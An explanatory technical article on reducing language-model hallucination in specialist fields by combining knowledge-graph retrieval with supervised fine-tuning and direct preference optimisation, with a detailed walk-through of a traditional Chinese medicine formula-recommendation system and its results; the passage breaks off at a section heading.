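# Combining knowledge-graph retrieval with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation to reduce hallucination in specialist domains

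## Hallucination, graph retrieval and the two kinds of fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large collections of text and writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are correct. This is a serious problem on specialist subjects, because an answer may contain a wrong dose or cite a statute that does not exist, and the person asking often cannot tell.

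Developers who want fewer such errors can try several methods without building a model from scratch. They can retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, which stores entities and the relations between them, and add those facts to the prompt with the question. They can also train the model further, either on specialist questions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other (often by direct preference optimisation). Research groups have combined these methods in systems for traditional Chinese medicine, river engineering, petroleum geology, agriculture, welding and law, expecting the combination to produce fewer errors than any single method.

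### Accuracy and faithfulness

These errors are usually called hallucination, which Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. An answer can have one of these faults without the other, so each needs its own term. Factual accuracy means that an answer agrees with the facts of the domain. Faithfulness means that it agrees with the material in the prompt, whether or not that material is true.

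For example, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, includes a question on the higher heating value of coal coke (the heat it releases when it burns) in million British thermal units per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8. Suppose a search system gives the model a page with the figure mistyped as 28.0. A model that answers 28.0 is faithful to the page but wrong, and a study that checks answers against a fuel handbook would count its answer as a hallucination. If the model instead disregards the page and answers 24.8 from its training, it is right but unfaithful, and a study that checks answers against the prompt would count that answer as the hallucination.

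Unfaithful additions can also be harmless. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which is not in the source text. The addition may well be true, but it still counts as a hallucination if the test is support from the supplied material. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless readers know whether the study measured factual accuracy or support from that material.

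### Why specialist questions are hard

Specialist facts are often rare. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots for short biographies and had people check each claim against Wikipedia. The share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. PerplexityAI had access to a search engine, but its score still fell by half. Those systems are long out of date, but the difficulty is general, because a fact that appears in only a few documents gives a model little to learn from.

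Exact values are a second difficulty. In the coke question, a grader would mark "25" as only partially correct, and an engineer who needs a figure to one decimal place would agree. Rules with exceptions are a third. *ZhiFangDanTai* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends herbal formulas in traditional Chinese medicine. One formula in its data is for a type of intestinal bleeding, but pregnant patients should not take it. An answer that left out this exception could be dangerous even if every sentence in it were correct.

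Current models still guess when they lack the fact, though some do so far more than others. On AA-Omniscience the model has no search tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. Jackson and colleagues, who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then compute

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of questions on which the model abstained. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

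These percentages are shares of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. The questions are also deliberately hard. The prompt contains no supporting material, so the test measures factual accuracy, not faithfulness. Argon guesses less than Carbon but also gets fewer questions right, which suggests that the tendency to guess is partly separate from how much a model has learned. This gives some hope that training can change that tendency.

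### Knowledge graphs, RAG and GraphRAG

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of an entity, a named relation and another entity. An example is "Sabo dam REQUIRES stability calculation" (a sabo dam holds back debris in a mountain stream). *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) describes the entities as the nodes of a network and the relations as its edges. An exception to a rule can have its own edge, and an expert who finds a mistaken edge can correct it without retraining any model.

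When a user asks a question, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. Conventional RAG converts the question and the source passages into lists of numbers, then selects the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

GraphRAG is retrieval-augmented generation that retrieves its material from a knowledge graph. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a language model builds the graph from documents and writes summaries of groups of related entities, and the system answers from those summaries. A graph summary, denoted $c$, is text that a model writes from retrieved graph content and that serves as context for the final answer. Because a model writes the summary, it can contain hallucinations, and an answer that follows it closely will then be faithful to the summary but false.

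Edge and colleagues found that GraphRAG gave more comprehensive and more diverse answers than conventional RAG. But they tested it on broad questions about a whole collection, such as "what are the main themes?", and deliberately avoided questions about specific low-level facts. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a graph helps a model state a heating value correctly, which requires separate evidence from the specialist systems.

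### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the graph summary and $y$ the answer that the model should learn to give. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $P_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer $y$ when its prompt contains $x$ and $c$. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

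$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

averaged over all the training examples. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the answer has probability 0.4 and the loss is 0.92 (the logarithms here are natural ones). If training raises both tokens to 0.9, the answer's probability becomes 0.81 and the loss falls to 0.21.

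In the system of Zhang and colleagues, $x$ is a description of symptoms and $y$ is a formula with explanations. Including $c$ trains the model on the same type of prompt that it will receive in use, so it can learn where in a summary to find the ingredients or the contraindications. However, the loss treats tokens the same way whether or not $c$ supports them. If the reference answer contains a contraindication that the summary lacks, training still raises the probability of that contraindication, which teaches the model to add statements that its context does not contain. Whether SFT improves faithfulness therefore depends on how well the reference answers match the summaries.

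### Direct preference optimisation

SFT has no way to represent a bad answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen ($y_w$, for "win") and one as rejected ($y_l$, for "lose"). Its loss, with the graph summary written out as part of the prompt, is

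$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, c)} \right)$$

again averaged over the training data. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ means the same as $P_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ above. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which DPO starts, normally the one that SFT produced. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets.

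The formula comes from an older and more laborious procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first train a separate reward model to give each answer a score $r$, and then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model. The best possible solution to that problem has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and solved for the reward, which gives

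$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling factor. $Z$ is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In the standard model of human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. The subtraction cancels $Z$, and what remains is the expression inside the loss. No separate reward model is necessary.

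In the coke question, suppose that $y_w$ is "24.8", $y_l$ is "28.0" and $\beta = 0.5$, and that the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and the wrong one 0.40. The model in training starts out identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. If training then moves the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.10, the ratio for the chosen answer becomes 2, with $\log 2 = 0.693$, and the ratio for the rejected answer becomes 0.25, with $\log 0.25 = -1.386$. The difference between the logarithms is 2.079, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1.040. Since $\sigma(1.040) = 0.739$, the loss falls to $-\log 0.739 = 0.303$.

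| | Probability of "24.8" | Probability of "28.0" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| After training, good outcome | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.303 |
| After training, poor outcome | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.303 |

Rafailov and colleagues show from the gradient that each DPO update pushes toward the correct answer $y_w$ and away from the wrong answer $y_l$, but a low loss does not prove that $y_w$ has become more likely. In the last row, $y_w$ is half as likely as it was and $y_l$ is one-sixteenth as likely, yet the loss is the same as in the row above because it depends only on how their probabilities have changed relative to each other. The probability lost by both has gone to other answers, which the pair gives no information about and which may be just as false.

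The constant $\beta$ governs how far the model will move. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same shift to 0.40 and 0.10 would bring the loss down only to 0.595, so there would be more left to gain from moving further. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. (The loss as printed in *ZhiFangDanTai* omits $c$ and the second $\beta$. This looks like a slip, since both return in the paper's proofs.)

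DPO's effect on hallucination depends heavily on who or what chooses the preferred answers. In Rafailov and colleagues' method, the reference model writes two answers and people pick the better one. If the chooser prefers a well-written false answer to a badly written true one, DPO will train the model toward the false answer.

### What each part could repair

Agrawal and colleagues trace language models' errors to three causes: the model misreads the question for lack of context, it never learned the fact, or it learned the fact but fails to produce it. Retrieval is the natural remedy when the model never learned the fact. A developer can also update the graph when a standard or drug label changes, whereas the model's parameters stay as they were. Retrieval does less to correct errors in reasoning. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes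 hallucinations caused by missing or misused knowledge from those caused by invalid reasoning, and treats retrieval mainly as a remedy for the first kind.

Supplying a fact does not ensure that the model will use it. PerplexityAI could search the web, and it would have scored 100% in the test by Min and colleagues if it had copied the right Wikipedia page word for word, but it scored 71.5%. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims and found that 13 contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia, sometimes by one word. For example, an athlete named Pitcher of the Week became Pitcher of the Year. SFT on prompts with context could teach the model to use the facts it is given. It can also teach the form of a good specialist answer, such as always ending a herbal recommendation with its contraindications.

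DPO is suited to correcting specific, recognisable errors. If a model tends to recommend a formula without the warning about pregnancy, a developer can pair that answer with one that includes the warning and train the model to prefer the second. However, DPO acts on the errors in its pairs, and the improvement may not carry over to others. It is also a poor way to add knowledge, because when both answers come from the model itself, the better one will seldom contain a fact that the model could not already produce.

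### Counting supported claims, and models as judges

To find out whether any of this works, someone has to score long answers in which true and false statements are mixed. The method of Min and colleagues, FActScore, breaks an answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information and checks each claim against a chosen source:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

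A model's FActScore is the average over the questions it answered. The score measures faithfulness when the source is the graph summary $c$, and factual accuracy when the source is an authoritative handbook, to the extent that the handbook is correct and complete. A true claim that the source omits counts as unsupported.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind FActScore: whether the source supports a claim is not open to dispute, all claims are equally important, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but in medicine some claims matter more than others. If an answer about a herbal formula makes ten claims, and the only false one is that the formula is safe in pregnancy, it scores 0.9, the same as if the only error were the dynasty in which the formula originated. Deleting the pregnancy claim raises the score to 1.0,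 because FActScore measures precision and ignores omissions. A method that makes answers shorter can therefore appear to reduce hallucination.

Human checking is slow and costly, so most studies use a language model instead. Min and colleagues built an automatic version of FActScore whose estimates for biographies came within 2% of the human ones. Other studies use a model to judge the whole answer. Jackson and colleagues gave their judge a reference answer for each question, and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched those of human graders better than three alternatives' did. Edge and colleagues, who had no reference answers, used a model to compare two answers and pick the better one on criteria such as comprehensiveness.

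A judge model deserves more trust when it has a reference answer. Comparing "28.0" with a reference of "24.8" is easy, and a reader can repeat the check. Without a reference, the judge can rely only on its training. In a specialist field it may lack the same rare facts as the model under test, and it is then likely to reward long, orderly and confident answers. Its verdicts on factual accuracy deserve the most trust when the researchers gave it a reliable reference and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of human experts.

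### The four-way comparison

Zhang and colleagues explain the options by analogy with an examination. A model on its own sits a closed-book exam. Fine-tuning is revision before a closed-book exam. GraphRAG turns it into an open-book exam with well-organised notes, and GraphRAG with fine-tuning adds a practice open-book exam beforehand. These four conditions, applied to one base model with the same questions and the same scoring, make up the four-way comparison. Here it is with invented scores for the percentage of correct answers:

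| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Without fine-tuning** | 40 | 70 |
| **With fine-tuning** | 50 | 72 |

A paper that reported only the baseline score of 40 and the combined score of 72 could report a gain of 32 points for the combination, though retrieval alone supplies 30 of them. A paper that compared the combination only with the fine-tuned model would report a gain of 22 points. A developer who already uses retrieval and is deciding whether to add fine-tuning needs to know that it adds 2 points, which can be calculated only if retrieval has been tested alone.

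Three results are enough to rank the combination above each of its parts, but the fourth, for the untouched model, is needed to tell whether each part helps on its own. If the untouched model had scored 60 instead of 40, fine-tuning would have made it worse, and beating the fine-tuned model would be no achievement. The fourth result is also needed to tell whether the parts reinforce each other. In the table, retrieval alone adds 30 points and fine-tuning alone adds 10, so the two together would score 80 if their gains were independent. The actual score of 72 means that they partly fix the same errors.

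A fair test of fine-tuning alone uses a separate model trained only on the questions and answers. A model trained on prompts that contain graph summaries learns to rely on them, so its score will be unfairly low if it is tested without them. If a system uses both SFT and DPO, separating their effects takes six results rather than four: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after SFT and DPO, each tested with and without retrieval.

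## How a Chinese medicine system turns graph summaries into training data

ZhiFangDanTai, the herbal-formula system of Zhang and colleagues, combines GraphRAG, SFT and DPO in one pipeline. A user describes some symptoms, and the system recommends a formula, lists its herbs and explains who should and should not take it. The graph summary $c$ has two uses in this design: it is part of the prompt when a user asks a question, and it is also part of every training example. (A "correct" answer in this field is one that agrees with the records and rules of traditional Chinese medicine, which is a separate question from whether the herbs work.)

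Zhang and colleagues describe most of the steps in enough detail for another team to reproduce them. They leave some decisions unspecified, and a few of these affect how many hallucinations the finished system could prevent.

### From 80,000 records to seven fields

The system starts with 80,000 formula records from two Chinese formula databases and two government agencies. Each record lists a disease, a formula, its ingredients, how to process them and instructions for use. One record lists Halloysite Decoction as the formula for chronic "intestinal wind" with bleeding, a traditional diagnosis for bleeding from the bowel. The patient boils halloysite (a clay mineral), coptis, magnolia bark, licorice root and Chinese angelica in water and drinks the liquid.

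The records lack contraindications, the tongue and pulse signs that practitioners use for diagnosis, and the role of each herb, all of which the system needs for its answers. Traditional theory has four roles: a sovereign herb treats the main complaint, and minister, assistant and courier herbs support, moderate or direct its action.

Zhang and colleagues filled these gaps with DeepSeek, a large language model. They annotated 50 records themselves, gave them to DeepSeek as examples, and had it expand the remaining records from each formula's name and ingredients. An expanded record has seven fields. The paper prints entries from all seven for a formula called Intestinal Wind Bleeding Pill:

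| Field | Entry | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Intestinal wind bleeding | Source record |
| Recommended formula | Intestinal Wind Bleeding Pill | Source record |
| Herbal ingredients | Dried persimmon cake (2 *liang*, a traditional weight) as sovereign herb, to stop the bleeding | Ingredients from source record, roles from DeepSeek |
| Applicable symptoms and population | Bloody stools, abdominal pain, bloating | DeepSeek |
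| Pulse and tongue diagnosis | Thready-weak or slippery pulse, pale-red tongue | DeepSeek |
| Contraindications | Pregnancy, "yin deficiency with fire" | DeepSeek |
| Preparation methods | Char the persimmon cakes, plums and indocalamus leaves | Source record |

The last column follows from what the source records contain. The warning about pregnancy, the most safety-critical entry in the table, therefore probably came from a language model's memory and not from a database. The 80,000 records had fifty annotated examples, or one in 1,600, and a model also checked and refined the rest. If DeepSeek left out a contraindication or invented one, every later stage will contain the error. A team with a limited budget for expert review would do well to spend it on the contraindications.

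### Building the graph

The system then divides the expanded records into chunks of 512 tokens, a size that matters because models miss things in long passages. Edge and colleagues used 600-token chunks and report that GPT-4 found almost twice as many entity references in them as in 2,400-token chunks. Short chunks can, however, separate a formula's name from its warning. Edge and colleagues make this less likely by overlapping neighbouring chunks by 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues mention no overlap, but a team could avoid the problem by giving each record its own chunk wherever it fits.

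A language model (the paper suggests DeepSeek-7B) then extracts the entities and relations from each chunk, and the team stores them in Neo4j, a graph database. Edge and colleagues add a check after the first pass. They ask the model whether it missed any entities and force it to answer yes or no. If it answers yes, they tell it that many are missing and have it try again. For a medical graph, this check is worth the extra model calls, because a contraindication missed during extraction cannot reach the summary.

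Building the graph also requires deciding when two names refer to the same thing. Edge and colleagues merge entities only if the names match exactly. Looser matching is risky with the herbal data, where Halloysite Decoction and Halloysitum Rubrum Decoction are separate records with similar names. Only the second contains dry ginger and sanguisorba root, so merging them would create a formula that neither record supports.

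The relations between entities are the least clear part of the design. Zhang and colleagues define only two types, "intra-category" for entities in the same group and "inter-category" for entities in different groups. They accidentally swap these definitions from one step to the next. Neither type distinguishes a herb that treats a condition from one that patients with that condition should avoid. Another team would do better to use named relations such as TREATS and CONTRAINDICATED IN.

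The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of entities with many edges among themselves. It starts with every entity in a group of its own and moves entities one at a time to whichever group gives the largest gain in modularity, a measure of how far the edges inside groups exceed what chance would produce. For a single entity $v$ joining a group $C$, the standard gain is

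$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{v,C}}{m} - \gamma\,\frac{k_v K_C}{2m^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $k_{v,C}$ the number of edges between $v$ and $C$, $k_v$ the number of edges that $v$ has in all, and $K_C$ the sum of that number over the entities in $C$. The constant $\gamma$ controls how small the groups will be. Suppose that a graph has 10 edges, $\gamma$ is 1, and a herb has 4 edges, of which 3 go to group A and 1 to group B. If $K_C$ is 8 for both groups, joining A gives a gain of $0.30 - 0.16 = 0.14$ and joining B a loss of $0.06$, so the herb joins A. After these moves the algorithm splits any group whose members are not properly connected, treats each group as a single node, and repeats the process. (The appendix to the paper prints a different expression for the gain, so a published implementation is a safer guide.)

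Zhang and colleagues report seven communities, which match the seven fields. Leiden alone seems unlikely to produce this result. Each formula has edges to its own disease, herbs and warnings, so the densest groups should each contain a single formula and its facts, whereas a community of contraindications has to combine warnings from thousands of unrelated formulas. The team most likely sorted Leiden's groups into the seven fields afterwards. Since every entity already comes from a known field, another team could probably skip the clustering and assign each entity to its field directly.

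### From the graph to a summary

When a question arrives, the system first expands the symptom description $x$ with related terms $x'$. An encoder $\mathbf{E}$ (a model that turns text into a list of numbers) then compares the expanded question with the contents of each community. The probability of retrieving a passage $A_i$ from community $i$ is

$$p(A_i \mid x, x') \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{E}(A_i) \cdot \mathbf{E}(x \,\Vert\, x')\big)$$

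where $\Vert$ means that the system joins the two texts. A passage that scores 3 on the product inside the brackets is therefore $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as one that scores 2. The search gives seven local answers, $A_1$ to $A_7$, one for each field, and a language model merges them into the summary $c$. The system can also keep the best two or three candidates at each stage. Zhang and colleagues recommend two for efficiency but use three in their main comparison.

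This method works better for symptoms than for contraindications. If a user reports bloody stools without mentioning pregnancy, the right warning may be no closer to the question than the warnings for a hundred other formulas. The summary could then pair one formula with the contraindications of another. The pseudocode in the appendix has a better procedure, and it is the version to rebuild. It finds the relevant entities and then adds their neighbours in the graph, so if the pill has an edge to "pregnancy", retrieving the pill also retrieves the warning.

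The original GraphRAG of Edge and colleagues has the same overall structure, known as map-reduce, in which a model answers from each part of the material separately (map) and then merges the answers (reduce). But its communities are topics rather than types of information, and a model summarises each one in advance, while building the index. To answer a question, the model writes partial answers from all the summaries at a chosen level of detail and scores each from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. The system then discards the answers that score zero and merges the best of the rest.

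Microsoft's *GraphRAG* developers later described this exhaustive search as expensive and inefficient, since many of the summaries are irrelevant to the question. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method in *ReTAG* and counted 3,129 summaries per question at the most detailed level for a collection of news articles. Their own system retrieves only the most relevant summaries, which is closer to what ZhiFangDanTai does. They also point out that a summary covering many topics tends to lose specific details, which is a good argument for keeping contraindications in a separate field so that the warnings aren't lost in a general description.

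Edge and colleagues train no model, so their summaries serve only to answer questions. ZhiFangDanTai also turns its summaries into training data.

### From a summary to a fine-tuning example

Each SFT item has three parts. The instruction is always the same: "Recommend a TCM formula and provide detailed explanations based on the symptoms". The input is the symptom description $x$ together with the summary $c$, and the output is the reference answer $y$. Zhang and colleagues used 60,000 such items. The paper does not print a complete one, but an item for Intestinal Wind Bleeding Pill could look like this (the wording is invented, and the facts come from the table above):

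| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Symptoms $x$ | Bloody stools, abdominal pain and bloating. |
| Summary $c$ | The symptoms suggest intestinal wind bleeding. Intestinal Wind Bleeding Pill is suitable, with dried persimmon cake as the sovereign herb. Avoid in pregnancy. |
| Answer $y$ | Take Intestinal Wind Bleeding Pill. The sovereign herb is dried persimmon cake (2 *liang*), which stops the bleeding. Char the persimmon cake before use. Do not take the pill during pregnancy. |

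The pregnancy warning is in both the summary $c$ and the answer $y$, so this item rewards the model for carrying it over. The dose and the charring step are only in $y$, so the item also rewards unsupported additions. This can be fixed simply by comparing each $y$ with its $c$ before training, then adding the missing facts to the summary or removing them from the answer.

The reference answers come partly from people and partly from a language model. Zhang and colleagues do not give the proportions, but the 50 examples are the only annotated records they count, so a model probably wrote nearly all of the 60,000 answers. The graph comes from the same expanded records, so $c$ and $y$ agree more often. This helps faithfulness, but DeepSeek's mistakes will also appear in both, and the SFT loss cannot reveal these shared mistakes.

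The best direct evidence for putting $c$ in the training prompt comes from an earlier system that trained on documents instead of graph summaries. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with and without documents in the prompt. Two of their tests required correct calls to software libraries (Hugging Face and TensorFlow), and another, PubMed, had yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. The scores are percentages:

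| Training | Test | Hugging Face | TensorFlow | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | Without documents | 61.1 | 86.6 | 59.7 |
| Without documents | With documents | 42.6 | 60.3 | 71.6 |
| With documents, short answers | With documents | 59.1 | 83.2 | 68.3 |
| With documents, answers with reasoning and quotations | With documents | 74.0 | 86.9 | 73.3 |

On both programming tests, a model trained without documents did much worse when it was given them. Training with documents recovered most of the loss, but the model beat one that never saw a document only when the reference answers also quoted the document and reasoned from it. On PubMed, documents helped even a model that had not trained with them. The results support matching the training prompt to the prompt in use, at least for an old and small model, but they also suggest that the form of the reference answers matters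 about as much. ZhiFangDanTai's reference answers explain the formula, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention them quoting the graph summary.

Unlike ZhiFangDanTai, RAFT also takes the precaution of putting four irrelevant documents in its training prompts and leaving the relevant one out of some of them. The best share of prompts with the relevant document ranged from 40% to 100% across three sets of questions. ZhiFangDanTai's graph includes the records its training items come from, so a summary will usually contain the answer, and the model rarely trains on summaries that don't. RAFT keeps the correct answer as the target even when the document is missing, which pushes the model to memorise. For a medical system, it may be safer to make the target a statement that the summary contains no suitable formula.

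Training and use also differ slightly. Another model must have written the summaries used to prepare the SFT data, because the tuned model did not exist yet. In use, the tuned model writes the summaries itself, although it was trained to write recommendations, not to merge local answers. A team can avoid this mismatch by keeping the original model for the summaries.

### From a summary to a preference pair

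For DPO, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same $x$ and $c$, and their scores decide which is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. Zhang and colleagues made 3,000 pairs in this way. For the symptoms and summary above, an invented pair could be:

| Label | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chosen $y_w$ | Take Intestinal Wind Bleeding Pill, which has dried persimmon cake as its sovereign herb. Do not take it during pregnancy. |
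| Rejected $y_l$ | Take Intestinal Wind Bleeding Pill, which has dried persimmon cake as its sovereign herb. It is suitable for all adults. |

This pair is useful because the answers differ in exactly the error that the developers want to remove. Whether the real pairs are this useful depends on the scorer. Zhang and colleagues say only that scores reflect the quality of the answers, and don't identify the scorer. It could have been a practitioner, another language model, a formula that measures overlap with the reference answer, or the fine-tuned model itself.

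Practitioners' judgements and scores based on shared words would produce quite different training data. A practitioner would probably reject the second answer at once, but the two answers might get similar scores. Automatic scoring can work when it measures the property the developers want. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of film reviews because they wanted to train a model to write positive ones. The equivalent here would be to check each answer against the source record, with extra weight on contraindications.

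Sampling both answers from the tuned model also limits how many pairs contrast an answer containing a given error with one that avoids it. If the model leaves out the pregnancy warning with probability $q$, independently in each answer, the two answers differ on this point with probability $2q(1-q)$. With $q$ at 10%, about 540 of 3,000 pairs would contain the contrast, but if SFT has already reduced $q$ to 1%, only about 59 would. From the remaining pairs, the model learns about other differences, such as style. Developers therefore need to construct pairs deliberately for rare and dangerous errors.

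The DPO loss printed in the paper mistakenly omits $c$ and one $\beta$, which would matter if someone copied the formula into code. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2, so without the second $\beta$, a change in the log-probability of the rejected answer would count five times as much as the same change for the chosen one. Without $c$, the model would learn to prefer answers with a pregnancy warning whether or not the summary contained one. The researchers trained with LlamaFactory, an open-source tool with its own DPO implementation, so the errors are probably only in the printed formula.

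The team trained the model on two graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. This was enough because they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. With eight examples per update, one pass through the SFT data takes 7,500 updates. The stated learning rate of 0.1 is probably another misprint, since it is around a thousand times higher than is usual for LoRA. The paper also gives two names for the base model, LLaMA3.2-7B and Llama3-Chinese-Chat, and Meta never released a 7-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

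### When the summary is wrong

An error in a summary affects training and use differently. If the summary $c$ is wrong and the target answer $y$ is right, the SFT item trains the model to depart from its context. A few such items might make the model more cautious, but many would teach it to ignore the summary. If both are wrong, the model learns the error and learns to copy from the summary.

In use, the model may follow a false summary even when it would have answered correctly without one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *RAG-Stress*, using trivia questions that a model could answer without any documents. They edited one statement in a supporting passage so that it pointed to a particular wrong answer, then counted how often the model gave that answer.

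Llama-3-8B, which is about the size of the model in ZhiFangDanTai, adopted the planted error in 35% to 45% of cases when it was told to treat the documents as the main source of truth, and in 23% to 31% when it could also rely on its own knowledge. The rates for the much stronger GPT-5.6 were about 20% and 8%. The errors in these tests concerned facts that the models knew. A model would know less about an obscure herbal formula, so it would probably accept more errors in the summary.

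Training a model to use retrieved text may make this worse. Four search agents, which are models trained by reinforcement learning to look things up, had the highest rates in the experiment, averaging 44% to 52% under the stricter instructions. Zhou and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training, since the systems differ in other ways. But the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to SFT on summaries as well. If following the context is nearly always right in training, the model has no incentive to learn when not to follow it.

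A summary that is only partly wrong also does damage, for example if six of the seven local answers are correct but the contraindications belong to another formula. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 fell steadily as the share of misleading text in the context rose, even on questions the models had answered correctly without retrieval.

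### Examples with conflicting sources

To address unreliable context, Zhang and colleagues added training examples in which sources contradict each other and the model has to notice the conflict and warn about it. The appendix lists six kinds of conflict. One is between classical texts and modern science, such as over cinnabar, a mercury ore that the texts treat as safe but that is toxic with long-term use. Another is between national laws, such as those on processed aconite, a poisonous plant that China permits as a medicine and Western countries ban. The other four concern regional habits, disagreements within traditional medicine, its differences from Western medicine, and general advice that is wrong for a particular patient.

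In an invented example of the first kind, $c$ would contain a classical recommendation of cinnabar and a modern note on its toxicity, and $y$ would mention the disagreement and advise against long-term use. Unlike an ordinary SFT item, this one gives the model a reason to compare the statements in its context.

The paper does not report the number of these examples or results for the system without them, so their effect is unknown. In a sample answer in the appendix, ZhiFangDanTai recommends an old formula that contains rhinoceros horn and adds that modern practice requires a substitute. The version with GraphRAG and no fine-tuning gives a similar warning about the horn, so the special examples cannot be the only explanation for such warnings.

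The method also works only if the model still has both conflicting claims when it writes its answer. The model that merges the seven local answers may already have dropped one claim, so a team that wants these warnings should instruct it to preserve disagreements. If the graph contains only the outdated claim about cinnabar, there is no contradiction to detect, and the model will most likely repeat the claim.

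## What the Chinese medicine experiments show

Zhang and colleagues tested ZhiFangDanTai on 5,000 records picked at random from the formula data they had collected, and on 7,600 patient consultations from Haodf.com, a Chinese medical website. Experts in traditional Chinese medicine supplied the correct formulas for the consultations.

The team used eight measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with the reference answer. The other six are specific to the field. Four of them cover forbidden herb combinations, the roles of the herbs, the clarity and completeness of the answer, and its logical order. The remaining two measure hallucination, and a higher score is better on both. The Counter Coarse Hallucination Rate (CCHR) rates the factual accuracy of whole answers, and FactScore applies the claim-by-claim method of Min and colleagues.

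| System | CCHR, collected | FactScore, collected | CCHR, clinical | FactScore, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA alone | 0.8721 | 0.9236 | 0.8135 | 0.7704 |
| TCMLLM (fine-tuned, no retrieval) | 0.8720 | 0.9240 | 0.8821 | 0.9123 |
| RAG | 0.8890 | 0.9330 | 0.7380 | 0.8145 |
| RAG + SFT | 0.9113 | 0.9436 | 0.9285 | 0.9324 |
| RAG + SFT + DPO | 0.9015 | 0.9444 | 0.9014 | 0.9046 |
| GraphRAG | 0.9151 | 0.9506 | 0.7595 | 0.8365 |
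| GraphRAG + SFT | 0.9126 | 0.9505 | 0.9290 | 0.9348 |
| GraphRAG + SFT + DPO (ZhiFangDanTai) | 0.9303 | 0.9741 | 0.9340 | 0.9371 |

The full system has the best score in every column, but it's less clear what the two hallucination measures mean. The paper doesn't name the source used to check claims for FactScore, so the score could reflect factual accuracy or faithfulness. CCHR may also be looser than its name suggests. An answer with no false claims has a FactScore of 1, so the share of such answers can't exceed the average FactScore under the same standard of truth. Yet for LLaMA alone on the clinical questions, CCHR is 0.81 and the average FactScore is 0.77. Either CCHR allows some errors or the two measures use different standards.

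### What SFT and DPO each changed

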